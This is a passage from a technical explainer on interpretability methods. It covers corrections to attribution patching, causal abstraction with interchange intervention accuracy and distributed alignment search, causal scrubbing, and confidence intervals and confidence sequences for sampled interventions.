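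These percentages are success rates on cases where the researchers already knew the exact effects, so they are not confidence levels for a new estimate or guarantees for any individual component. In GPT-2, the failures were concentrated in the first layer, where the typical estimate of L₃ was more than 30 times that of the middle layers. A researcher studying early heads could therefore expect a success rate well below 82%.

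### Spending a few exact measurements well

Curvature corrections can also take longer than the exact patches they are meant to replace. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) timed both on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B. Correcting 256 neurons took about 19 seconds per layer. Exact patches, which run quickly in large batches, took 1.3 to 2.6 seconds for the neurons with the largest estimates and left less total error.

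Zhang and Wang describe a shortcut that computes the corrections for all components with one Hessian-vector product, but this adds interactions with components that the patch would leave unchanged. On IOI in Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that the root sum of squares of these interaction terms was, in the median case, 77 times a head's own curvature term. Unless the interaction terms largely cancel, the shortcut gives a very different correction from the head's own curvature term alone.

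The alternative that Zhang and colleagues proposed in October 2026, Guided-AP, uses exact measurements to learn how the cheap estimates go wrong. Write gᵢ for the gradient estimate of component i and Δᵢ for its exact effect. The final value is

- Δᵢ if the researcher measured the component
- gᵢ + c if not, where c is a correction learned from the measured components

They allow 256 exact measurements per layer on a single prompt. They first sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and measure eight neurons from each group, 64 in total. The correction c is the median of Δᵢ − gᵢ in this sample. They use the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

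Compared with spending the same time only on exact patches of the largest estimates, Guided-AP changes the total absolute error by a simple sum:

reduction in error = H − E − C

Here H (a single number, not the Hessian) is the benefit of the best possible common correction, E is the loss from estimating that correction, and C is the error that the extra patches of large estimates would have removed. The method helps when H exceeds E + C, which is likely when most errors have the same sign and lie close to their median.

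On Gemma-2-9B, the error was 17% lower for IOI, 20% lower for subject–verb agreement and 26% lower for factual recall, at equal runtime. The errors were already small. On a subset of the IOI prompts, the total error fell from 1.29% to 0.95% of the total effect. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the gain is mainly in estimating many small effects more accurately. The reduction in error shrank to between 10% and 23% when Zhang and colleagues recomputed the exact scores with higher numerical precision, which suggests that rounding caused part of the error common to both methods.

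The sample has to be representative. Applying the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates to the rest raised the total error in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled it on IOI in Gemma-2-9B.

### Approximation error and sampling error

When a researcher averages gradient estimates over n prompts, the result differs from the true mean effect θ for two reasons:

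mean of g in the sample − θ = (mean of g in the sample − E[g]) + (E[g] − θ)

The first bracketed term is the sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts. The second is the approximation error, which does not depend on n.

Suppose a head's true mean effect is 1.00, its gradient estimates average 0.80, and both vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 25 prompts, a typical 95% interval for the gradient estimates runs from 0.60 to 1.00. With 10,000 prompts, it runs from 0.79 to 0.81. The second interval almost certainly excludes the true value, because it accounts for the spread of the estimates but not their bias. Exact patches on seven prompts have a standard error of 0.19, which is smaller than the bias of 0.20 that remains in the gradient estimates on any number of prompts.

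On the tasks that Zhang and colleagues studied, the approximation had a systematic error that remained after averaging over prompts. Averaging would have removed much of the error if the approximation had been too high on some prompts and too low on others. They compared gradient and exact averages over the same 100 prompts, so the difference between the two did not come from sampling. Most of the remaining error had the same sign across heads.

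#### Correcting an average

A systematic error can be estimated from a small sample. The corrected average is

(mean of g over all prompts) + (mean of Δ − g over a few prompts with exact measurements)

If those few prompts are a random sample, the approximation error cancels in expectation. The remaining sampling error is small if the gradient estimate is wrong by a similar amount on every prompt. In the example, if Δ − g has a standard deviation of 0.1, then combining 25 exact measurements with 10,000 gradient estimates gives a standard error of about 0.02, compared with 0.10 for the 25 exact measurements alone.

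Zhang and colleagues used this correction for attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 1,600 exact measurements from 50 earlier prompts. On factual recall, it reduced the error in the estimated average effects by 75% to 79%, although the measurements covered only 13% to 18% of the heads. Averaging the same measurements without the gradient estimates gave 6 to 15 times as much error across the tasks.

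But on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction made the error 52% larger. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they measured heads on prompts where the estimates were large rather than on random prompts. Suppose Δ − g for some head is −0.5 on the 10% of prompts where its estimate is large and +0.1 on the others. The true average is +0.04, but measurements from the first group alone would give a correction of −0.5.

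Even where the correction worked, learning it took time that could have gone to exact patches. It was projected to be worth that time only in analyses of more than about 500 to 2,700 prompts. At 100 prompts, exact patches of the heads with the largest estimates left less error on every task than the correction did.

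## Testing whether a simpler causal model matches the network

An effect estimate measures how much a component affects the output, but not what the component computes. In the network that adds three digits, a location that stores x + y and one that stores y + z could have the same average effect. To tell them apart, researchers write a simpler causal model, use it to predict the result of each intervention, and compare the predictions with the network's actual results.

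### Translating between the two models

Take the algorithm that computes P = x + y and then outputs O = P + z, and suppose that the network stores x + y at a location L. A state of the network is the list of all its activations on one run. A state of the algorithm is a list of five numbers: x, y, z, P and O. Two maps connect them:

- The state map, τ, translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. To find P, it reads the activations at L and returns the number they represent.
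- The intervention map, ω, translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. Overwriting L with its activations from a run on (4, 5, 9) becomes "set P to 9".

The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if intervening and then translating always gives the same state as translating and then intervening. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, add a map δ for the inputs and state the condition as follows, in slightly changed notation:

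τ(N(b; i)) = A(δ(b); ω(i))

N(b; i) is the state the network reaches on base input b under intervention i, and the right-hand side is the state the algorithm reaches under the translated intervention. With b = (1, 2, 3) and P set to 9, the algorithm ends with O = 12, so the equation holds only if the network also outputs 12. The equation has to hold for every input and every permitted intervention.

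The equation alone puts few limits on the maps, since τ could compute P from the whole network. Researchers therefore usually look for a constructive abstraction, in which each variable of the algorithm has its own group of network parts and the groups don't overlap. τ computes each variable from its own group and ignores any parts that belong to no group. τ also determines ω. An intervention on the network translates to "set P to 9" if τ maps the network states it allows to exactly the algorithm states with P = 9. Overwriting half the neurons at L may have no translation, in which case the condition doesn't apply to it.

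The algorithm can have far fewer connections than the network. Geiger and colleagues point out that the activations at L may depend on z and even correlate with it. The abstraction requires only that later layers do not use z from L.

### Average and worst-case agreement

Trained networks rarely meet the exact condition everywhere. *Causal Abstraction* relaxes it with three choices, which are a measure of similarity between two states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the similarities. In interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), similarity is whether the outputs match, the interventions are interchange interventions drawn at random, and the statistic is the mean.

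The statistic could also be the largest discrepancy over all permitted interventions, which Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern considered when they extended the theory to approximate models in 2019. The mean and the maximum can rank networks differently. Suppose one network is off by 1 on 10% of interchanges, and another is off by 20 on 0.1% of them. The mean errors are 0.1 and 0.02, which favours the second network, but the largest errors are 1 and 20, which favours the first.

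A random sample is weak evidence about the worst case. If 0.1% of interchanges fail, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no failure.

IIA is also more lenient than the exact condition because it compares only outputs. If an algorithm has two intermediate steps and a researcher overwrites the first, the network location assigned to the second may take a value that differs from the algorithm's, even when the final outputs match.

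### Interchange interventions on the addition network

With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 9) as the source, each hypothesis about what L stores leads to a different output:

| Content of L | Value copied from the source | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| y + z | 5 + 9 = 14 | 1 + 14 = 15 |
| x + y + z | 4 + 5 + 9 = 18 | 18 |
| Nothing the network uses | – | 6 |

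A hypothesis's IIA estimate is the share of sampled pairs on which the network matches its prediction. Some of those matches can come from pairs on which a rival hypothesis makes the same prediction. For a base (x, y, z) and a source (x′, y′, z′), the hypothesis that the network stores x + y predicts x′ + y′ + z, and the hypothesis that it stores y + z predicts x + y′ + z′. These predictions are equal whenever x′ − x = z′ − z, which is true of 6.7% of all pairs of inputs. A network that stores y + z would therefore have an IIA of 0.067 for the hypothesis that it stores x + y.

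The inflation is small here because the sum can take 28 values. Suppose instead that the network reports only whether the sum is at least 14, which is true for half of all inputs. The two hypotheses now predict the same answer on 61% of pairs, so the wrong one gets an IIA of 0.61. If the network always matches the hypothesis on those pairs, then

IIA = 0.61 + 0.39r

where r is the accuracy on the pairs that separate the two hypotheses. An IIA of 0.90 corresponds to an r of only 0.74. It is therefore more informative to report accuracy on the separating pairs alone, for each rival that seems plausible.

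A cruder way to split the pairs doesn't require specifying a rival model. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) reports accuracy separately for pairs where the source changes the variable (sensitivity) and pairs where it doesn't (invariance). An intervention with no effect has perfect invariance, so only the sensitivity would reveal the problem. But sensitivity doesn't rule out every rival, because even when the source changes x + y, a model whose variable is y + z can make the same prediction.

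#### The first large test

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied interchange interventions to a network that reads two sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correct labels came from a rule-based procedure that works out the relations between matching phrases and combines them. The candidate algorithms were based on this procedure. Each computes one intermediate relation, such as the one between the sentences' objects, and uses it to get the answer. For each algorithm, the researchers searched the network for a location that might hold this relation.

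A BERT model was right on 88.5% of test examples, while an LSTM, an older kind of network, was right on 46.3%. BERT partly reproduced the structure of the algorithms, but the LSTM did not. The LSTM was still right on 99.4% of its training examples, so a network can learn the labels it is shown without this structure.

Geiger and colleagues reported the largest set of inputs with no failed interchange, rather than IIA. Pîslar and colleagues consider this measure too rigid. IIA is a mean, so it allows for occasional failures but doesn't show where they occur.

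### Learning where a variable is stored

A low IIA can mean that the algorithm is wrong or that the researcher tested the wrong location. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation of the early experiments, which could miss a structure that was present.

The right location may not even be a set of neurons. Suppose two neurons store P = x + y and z together:

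h₁ = 0.6P − 0.8z and h₂ = 0.8P + 0.6z

A later layer can recover P as 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ and z as −0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂, then add them. On the base (1, 2, 3), P and z are both 3, so the neurons' values are (−0.6, 4.2). On the source (4, 5, 9), they are (−1.8, 12.6). Copying h₁ alone gives an output of 6.24, and copying h₂ alone gives 17.76. Neither is close to 12, because each neuron mixes P with z.

The swap changes the base along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The source and base differ by 6 in this direction, and adding 6 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base gives (3.0, 9.0). P is now 9, z is still 3, and the output is 12.

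Distributed alignment search (DAS), which dates from 2023, learns such directions. For a layer with activations h, the swap is

h ← h(base) + RRᵀ(h(source) − h(base))

where R is a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The search has four steps:

1. Choose a layer and a number of directions, k, and start from an arbitrary R.
2. For each training pair, run the interchange on the algorithm to get the target output.
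3. Run the network on the base with the swap above, and measure how much probability it gives to the target.
4. Adjust R by gradient descent to raise that probability. The network's own weights stay fixed.

A later version, boundless DAS, also learns how many directions to use.

#### Why the learned map needs held-out pairs

DAS chooses R to make the network agree with the algorithm, so agreement on the training pairs partly results from the search. The search has a lot of freedom. Pîslar and colleagues looked for 256 directions in a layer of GPT-2 small, across every position of a short prompt. Their matrix has about a million entries, and their task has exactly a million ordered pairs of inputs. Agreement on pairs not used for fitting is much better evidence that the algorithm matches the network. These held-out pairs should also use new inputs, because two pairs that share an input are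 not independent.

Choosing the best of many layers also biases the estimated IIA upward, even if each rotation is tested on fresh pairs. Suppose 26 layers all have a true IIA of 0.80, and a researcher estimates each from 100 pairs, with a standard error of 0.04. If the errors are independent, the highest estimate will typically be about 0.88. Chang and colleagues therefore use three sets of pairs: one to fit the directions, one to choose the layer and the number of directions, and one to measure the final IIA.

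#### Results on larger models

Searching every layer takes a lot of computation. PLOT, the method of Chang and colleagues, narrows the search by comparing effects on the output. It records how the algorithm's output changes when each of its variables takes a source value, and how the network's output changes when each candidate location takes one. It then matches variables to locations with similar effects using optimal transport, a mathematical method for pairing two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. DAS runs only at the selected locations.

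They tested this on Gemma-2-2B with multiple-choice questions. A prompt states that the sky is blue, asks for the colour of the sky, and lists four colours labelled A to D. The algorithm first finds the position of the right colour and then looks up its letter. The table gives the IIA on test pairs, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Position | Letter | Average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
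| DAS at every layer | 0.922 | 0.870 | 0.896 | 510 |
| DAS at layers chosen by PLOT | 0.881 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 25 |
| PLOT with principal components | 0.764 | 0.958 | 0.861 | 68 |

The method in the last row does not learn a rotation. It swaps the layer's activations along the directions in which they vary most, and scales the size of the swap. For the letter, it did better than DAS on test pairs, so DAS does not always find the best intervention, and its score of 0.87 may underestimate how well the algorithm fits.

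A high score also does not identify a unique location. In one of the five runs, DAS placed the letter in 512 dimensions of layer 20 when it searched every layer, and in 128 dimensions of layer 24 when PLOT chose the layer. The two searches' average scores for this variable differ by 0.001. The letter could be present at both layers, since later layers often carry forward what earlier ones computed. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a high IIA supports a match on the pairs tested but does not establish an exact abstraction.

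### Finding the inputs on which a model holds

An IIA of 0.7 could mean that an algorithm matches the network on most inputs and fails on a recognisable few, or that it is wrong for every input but often predicts the right output by chance. Pîslar and colleagues ran into this problem with a GPT-2 small model that they had fine-tuned to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10. They used DAS to test seven hypotheses at each of the 12 layers: that the layer stores x, y or z alone, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three.

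Up to layer 4, each number could be located separately, but by layer 11 only the full sum remained. In between, every hypothesis except the full sum was only partly accurate. Among the two-number sums, x + y was the most accurate, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can use x but not z when it processes y.

The full sum had an IIA of 1 at every layer, including the early ones where the network had not yet added anything. If a swap transfers all the information about the three numbers, the network produces the source's answer. The full-sum hypothesis does not specify any intermediate steps, and Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model.

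#### Combining several algorithms

Their remedy is to assign different inputs to different algorithms. For example, a combined model might add x and y first when x is at most 3, add y and z first when x is from 4 to 6, and use the trivial model otherwise. The strength of the combined model is the share of inputs it assigns to a non-trivial algorithm, here 60%. A researcher can then set a minimum IIA and look for the strongest model that reaches it.

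The search treats each input as a point in a graph. For each algorithm, the line between two inputs has a weight of 1 if the interchange succeeds in both directions, 0.5 if it succeeds in one, and 0 if it fails in both. The procedure is greedy:

1. For each algorithm, sort the inputs by how well they do with all the others.
2. Add inputs in that order for as long as the average weight among them stays at or above the required IIA.
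3. Keep the algorithm that covers the most inputs, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.

At layer 7 of the addition network, combined models covered more inputs than single models when the required IIA was 0.9 or higher. At 0.8, the difference disappeared. The second task, which had 64 possible inputs, was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". At layer 10, with a required IIA of 1, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs. Some combinations of two algorithms covered 75%, and one combination covered 88%.

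The 75% is weaker evidence than it looks, because interventions with no effect could also reach it. Each intermediate variable in this task has two possible values, so half of the inputs share a value. Within that half, the algorithm predicts that a swap changes nothing, so an intervention with no effect would pass every test. A second two-valued variable can cover half of the remaining inputs in the same way, bringing the total to 75%. The combination that reached 88% did better than this baseline. In the addition task, only a tenth of inputs share a given value of x, so interventions with no effect are less likely to produce large regions there.

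The method also doesn't test pairs of inputs from different regions, because it only requires each algorithm to work on interchanges within its own region. If two algorithms each cover half of the inputs, the score excludes half of all pairs.

#### Predicting where an algorithm will work

A region chosen after seeing the results may be just a list of inputs that happened to succeed. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) address this in *Bucketing the Good Apples* by testing whether membership in the region is predictable. They start with inputs that the network answers correctly and connect two inputs if interchanges succeed in both directions for every variable. They then search for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the bucket.

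Their simplest case is a version of GPT-2 small trained to compute (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where each of the three conditions is true half the time. DAS found a location in layer 7 that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. In the bucket that the search returned, "o₁ and o₂" was nearly always false, so the final answer nearly always equaled o₃. This suggests that the location holds o₃ rather than the final answer.

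The IIA supports this reading. If the location holds o₃, a swap gives the predicted answer whenever o₃ is true in the source, which is half the time. When o₃ is false in the source, the swap gives the predicted answer only if "o₁ and o₂" has the same value in both inputs, which has a probability of 0.625. The expected IIA is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.81, close to the observed 0.78.

Li and colleagues then added "o₁ and o₂" to the algorithm as a variable and repeated the procedure. An earlier location that partly matched this variable held o₁. This let them recover the whole formula from the final answer alone. They also ruled out the equivalent formula "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)", which testing ordinary inputs and outputs could not have done.

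A more realistic case used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The prompt contains ten facts, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the fact's position in the list. Only 24% of pairs were connected, but the bucket consisted mainly of questions about the first three facts and the last one. On new inputs, a classifier that used only the position selected a group with an IIA of 90%, and one that used features of the model's internal activations selected a group with an IIA of 98%. This is good evidence of a real boundary, because the classifiers were not given the new inputs' interchange results. The region is still small. If questions cover the ten positions evenly, four positions account for 40% of inputs but only 16% of pairs.

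In the third case, Li and colleagues used a version of DAS to find where Llama-3.1-8B stores the language of a city, separately from facts such as its country. The IIA on held-out pairs was only 14.3%, but the search found two buckets with an IIA of about 98%, one dominated by English-speaking cities and the other by Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing, so an intervention with no effect would also score highly here. Li and colleagues conclude that the learned directions keep cities with the same language together but fail to represent language in general. The 98% supports the first of these claims only if the directions are known to affect the output.

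Most of their hypotheses concern a single variable. They expect large buckets to be harder to find when several variables interact, because small errors accumulate.

### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually test one variable at a time. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a whole hypothesis at once and returns a single number.

The hypothesis consists of two graphs and a correspondence between them. One graph describes the network's computation, including the score of its output, and the other is the proposed interpretation. The correspondence assigns each node of the interpretation to its own node in the network, and every connection in the interpretation must also exist in the network. The correspondence doesn't have to specify how the activations encode a value, so a researcher can test the hypothesis without a state map.

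In Redwood Research's example, a network receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, node A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, node B does the same for the second, and node D combines the two results with "or", while node C and the third number don't matter. If the hypothesis is right, swapping A's activations between the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) doesn't affect the network's output, because the first number is greater than 3 in both. Replacing C's activation with its activation on any other input doesn't affect the output either.

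The algorithm makes all such replacements together, working backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random.
2. For each node that feeds into the current one and has a meaning under the hypothesis, draw a random input that gives this meaning the same value. Compute the node's activation by repeating the procedure with that input as the new reference.
3. For nodes that the hypothesis treats as unimportant, use their activations on a random input, the same one for all unimportant nodes that feed into the current node.
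4. On reaching the network's input, use the current reference input.
5. Score the final output, and average the score over many repetitions.

A single run can therefore combine pieces of many inputs, up to 51 in one of Redwood Research's tests. Unlike an interchange intervention, which usually predicts a new answer, every replacement here is one that should leave the behaviour as it was. The result is normally a share of the network's performance, computed from its average loss (its error on the task):

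share recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − normal loss)

The shuffled loss is the loss when the correct answers are randomly reassigned among the inputs. A hypothesis scores 100% if it preserves the network's performance and 0% if it does no better than shuffled answers.

#### Results on two small models

Redwood Research tested a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The basic claim was that three heads supply the important information. Two check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. Two more detailed claims described how these heads get their information, one for the first two heads and one for the third. The test recovered 88% of the performance when the basic claim was combined with the detailed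 claim about the first two heads, 84% with the one about the third head instead, and 72% with both. More detailed claims allow more replacements, which gives the test more chances to reveal errors.

The other test concerned induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B after the next A. The standard account of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35%. Redwood Research raised the figure to 86% by revising the account, for example by letting the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one. Each revision let more information through and left less to replace, so it would probably have raised the score somewhat even if it had been wrong.

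It is hard to say how good 72% or 86% is. One of the researchers later wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and was unsure whether such explanations were mostly right or basically wrong. The team gave up interpretability research a few months after the project, partly because of these results.

#### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

The least informative hypothesis, that every node matters and carries all the information about the input, always passes because it permits no replacements, so the scrubbed network is identical to the original. How strongly a good score supports a hypothesis therefore depends on the replacements that the hypothesis permits.

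A hypothesis can also name the wrong feature. If two features always occur together in the dataset, they permit the same replacements, so causal scrubbing gives the same result for both. If they are only correlated, scrubbing with the wrong one may reduce performance only a little.

Leaving out a component that hurts performance can hide other omissions. If a hypothesis about indirect object identification (IOI) ignores the Negative Name Movers, the test replaces their activations with those from random inputs, so they suppress the correct name less reliably. The resulting gain in performance can offset the damage from leaving out useful components and give an incomplete hypothesis a high score.

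Something similar happens with noise. Suppose two parts of a network each add the same random error e to the output, with mean zero and variance σ². Their sum, 2e, has a mean square of 4σ². If the hypothesis treats the errors as unrelated, scrubbing draws them from different inputs and the mean square falls to 2σ², which makes the scrubbed network more accurate than the real one.

Finally, changes in error on different inputs can cancel in the average. Suppose a network adds several numbers, the last of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and always returns 3 too much. The hypothesis that the last number has no effect is then false. Scrubbing under this hypothesis replaces the last number at random, so the network's answer is 1 too high on a quarter of runs, 5 too high on another quarter, and 3 too high on the rest. The mean absolute error is still 3, so the hypothesis scores 100%.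 Comparing the scrubbed and original outputs input by input would show that it is wrong.

Redwood Research proposes an adversarial check in which a critic tries to change the score by adding details to the hypothesis. A critic who added the Negative Name Movers would lower the score and reveal the omission. But adding the last number in the example above would leave the mean error at 3, so this check also needs the input-by-input comparison.

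## Confidence intervals for sampled interventions

Interchange intervention accuracy, patching recovery and causal scrubbing all produce an average over a sample of runs. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the average over all possible runs. Its validity depends on how the researcher drew the sample and decided when to stop sampling.

### A sample size fixed in advance

Hoeffding's inequality, introduced earlier, gives the simplest interval. For n scores between 0 and 1, its half-width at confidence 1 − δ is √(ln(2/δ)/2n). To get a half-width of ε, the researcher therefore needs

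n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

At 95% confidence, a half-width of 0.05 requires 738 runs and a half-width of 0.01 requires 18,445. For the guarantee to hold, the runs must be independent and drawn from the stated distribution of inputs and interventions, and n must be chosen without looking at the results. The distribution of scores can have any shape.

The interval has to be wide enough for the worst case, in which half of the scores are 0 and half are 1. The scores of a faithful model are nearly all alike, so other methods can give much narrower intervals. The table compares five methods on the addition network from the first section, where one researcher found that 182 of 200 pairs agreed, and on an invented sample with no disagreements:

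| 95% interval | 182 of 200 agree | 200 of 200 agree |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.81 to 1 | 0.90 to 1 |
| Normal | 0.87 to 0.95 | 1 to 1 |
| Bootstrap | 0.87 to 0.95 | 1 to 1 |
| Wilson | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.98 to 1 |
| Exact binomial | 0.86 to 0.95 | 0.98 to 1 |

The normal interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The bootstrap draws many new samples of 200, with replacement, from the 200 observed results and takes the middle 95% of their means. Both methods estimate the spread from the sample alone, so a sample without failures gives an interval of zero width. The exact binomial interval keeps every value of θ under which the observed count would not be unusually high or low. Wilson's interval approximates this by computing the standard error from each candidate θ.

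*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared these methods, except Hoeffding's, on simulated benchmarks with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap interval also contained it less than 95% of the time. Wilson's interval performed well, and the exact interval was somewhat wider than necessary.

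The shortfall is much worse near 1, the range that matters for claims of faithfulness. If the true agreement is 0.99, a sample of 100 pairs has a 37% chance of containing no failures. The normal interval is then the single point 1, which excludes the true value, so its coverage is at most 63%. The exact and Wilson intervals work only when each pair scores 0 or 1. For a recovery fraction, the researcher needs Hoeffding's bound or one of the betting methods below.

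#### When no run fails

A sample without failures has a simple bound of its own. If a share p of all interventions fail, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that the data leave plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 200 successes in a row, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1.5%. It takes 299 successes in a row to show that it is at most 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is at most 0.1%. This bound shrinks as 1/n, while Hoeffding's shrinks only as 1/√n. After 299 runs without a failure, a one-sided Hoeffding bound still allows a failure rate of 7%. Neither bound limits how severe the remaining failures are.

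### Samples that are not independent

#### Shared templates

Prompts from one template tend to have similar scores, so each additional prompt adds less information than one from a new template. If m prompts come from each template and the correlation between scores from the same template is ρ, the variance of the mean grows by a factor known as the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how drawing problems from fewer templates affects the uncertainty in a language model's score on a school mathematics benchmark, where each template generates many variants. The study concerned accuracy rather than interventions, but the statistics are the same. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants from each of ten templates. Intervals that treated the 100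 problems as independent were about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only about half the time.

The correlation was about 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7, so the 100 problems from ten templates gave about as much information as 13 independent problems. The formula predicts that the standard deviation will grow by a factor of 2.8, which is less than the measured increase. Qiu attributes the difference to the 100-template samples, which varied unusually little because they used a large share of the available templates.

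If the within-template correlation ρ were only 0.1, the 100,000 IOI sentences that Wang and colleagues generated from 15 templates would estimate the average effect for sentences of this kind only as precisely as 150 sentences from 150 templates. But if the claim covers only those 15 templates, in fixed proportions, the correlation does not reduce precision, because the choice of templates adds no uncertainty.

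A standard remedy is to resample whole templates instead of individual prompts when computing the interval, but this works poorly with few templates. In Qiu's experiment, these 95% intervals had 97% coverage with 50 templates but only 85% with ten. Estimating ρ from other questions and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect raised coverage to at least 93%. The best solution is to write more templates, since no formula can recover information about templates missing from the sample.

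#### Pairs from one pool

Interchange interventions create a less obvious kind of dependence. A researcher with 100 inputs can form 9,900 ordered pairs of base and source, but each input appears in 198 of them, so one unusual input affects many results. Hoeffding's formula assumes independent samples, so the half-width of 0.014 it gives for n = 9,900 is not justified.

Suppose the interchange fails whenever the base or the source is one of a certain 10% of inputs. The true failure rate is then 19%. A random pool of 100 inputs could easily contain 7 or 13 of these inputs instead of 10, which would make the pool's failure rate 13.6% or 24.4%. Running every pair gives the pool's exact failure rate, but that rate can differ from the true one by several times 0.014.

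Statisticians call an average over all pairs from a sample a U-statistic. *Concentration-based confidence intervals for U-statistics* (2019) traces the first error bounds for such averages to Hoeffding's 1963 paper. The bounds come from breaking the sum into sums of independent terms. For example, a pool of 100 inputs can be split into 50 pairs with no input in common, and averaging the means of all such splits gives the average over all 9,900 pairs. Hoeffding's bound therefore holds with n = 50, and the half-width is 0.19. Janson's *Large Deviations for Sums of Partly Dependent Random Variables* extends the method to other kinds of dependence.

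This is a worst-case figure, and using all the pairs normally gives a more accurate estimate than using 50 of them. But drawing new inputs for every pair is the safe way to get a narrow interval. For tasks like IOI, where a program generates the sentences, new inputs require little beyond the extra forward passes.

### Checking results during the experiment

Researchers often check the running average every few hundred interventions and stop when the result is clear. A 95% interval computed at a fixed n has a 5% chance of missing θ. If researchers compute a new interval at every check and stop as soon as one supports the claim, each check adds another chance of error, and they are more likely to stop when the average happens to be too favourable.

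Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated repeated significance checks in an experiment that compares two groups. With 100 checks and a rule to stop at the first result significant at the 5% level, 37.6% of the simulated experiments produced a false positive. A method designed for repeated checks reduced this to 2.2%.

The solution is a confidence sequence, which has one interval Cₙ for every sample size and satisfies

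P(θ is in Cₙ for every n ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability statement for a confidence sequence covers the intervals at every n together, whereas for ordinary intervals it holds separately at each n. If every interval contains θ, so does the one at which the researcher stops, whatever the reason for stopping. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, point out that the researcher can also decide to continue after seeing the results, without having named a final sample size.

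#### Spending the error probability

The simplest confidence sequence, which Asiaee uses as a baseline, applies Hoeffding's bound at every n and divides the permitted error among them. The share for sample size n is

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these shares add up to δ. With δ = 0.05, the first run gets 0.0304, the second 0.0076, the third 0.0034, and so on. The probability that at least one interval misses θ is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, so it is at most 0.05. Putting δₙ into Hoeffding's formula gives the half-width

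bₙ = √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n)

At n = 2,000 this is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a sample size fixed in advance. The sequence needs about 12,500 runs to reach 0.030, so being able to stop at any time requires about six times as many runs.

Much of this extra width is avoidable, because the rule allows for a check after every run even though the averages after 1,999 and 2,000 runs are almost the same. A researcher who plans 20 checks, one after every 100 runs, can give each an error probability of 0.0025, which makes the half-width at the last check 0.041. Howard and colleagues built confidence sequences that use the similarity between successive averages. One of them is at most twice as wide as the normal interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

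Giving up validity beyond some maximum sample size also makes intervals narrower. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) derives intervals that allow any number of checks between a starting sample size m and a chosen multiple of m. This suits an experiment with a fixed amount of computing. The guarantee is approximate and relies on m being large, so these intervals, like the normal interval, could be unreliable when failures are rare.

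### Confidence sequences from betting

A different construction makes use of how little the scores vary. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, describe it as a game. For each candidate value m of the mean, a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the claim that θ = m. After n runs with scores Y₁ to Yₙ, the capital is

Kₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m))

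The gambler chooses each bet λ before seeing the next score. A positive bet makes money when the score is above m, and a negative one when it is below. The limits on λ keep the capital from becoming negative.

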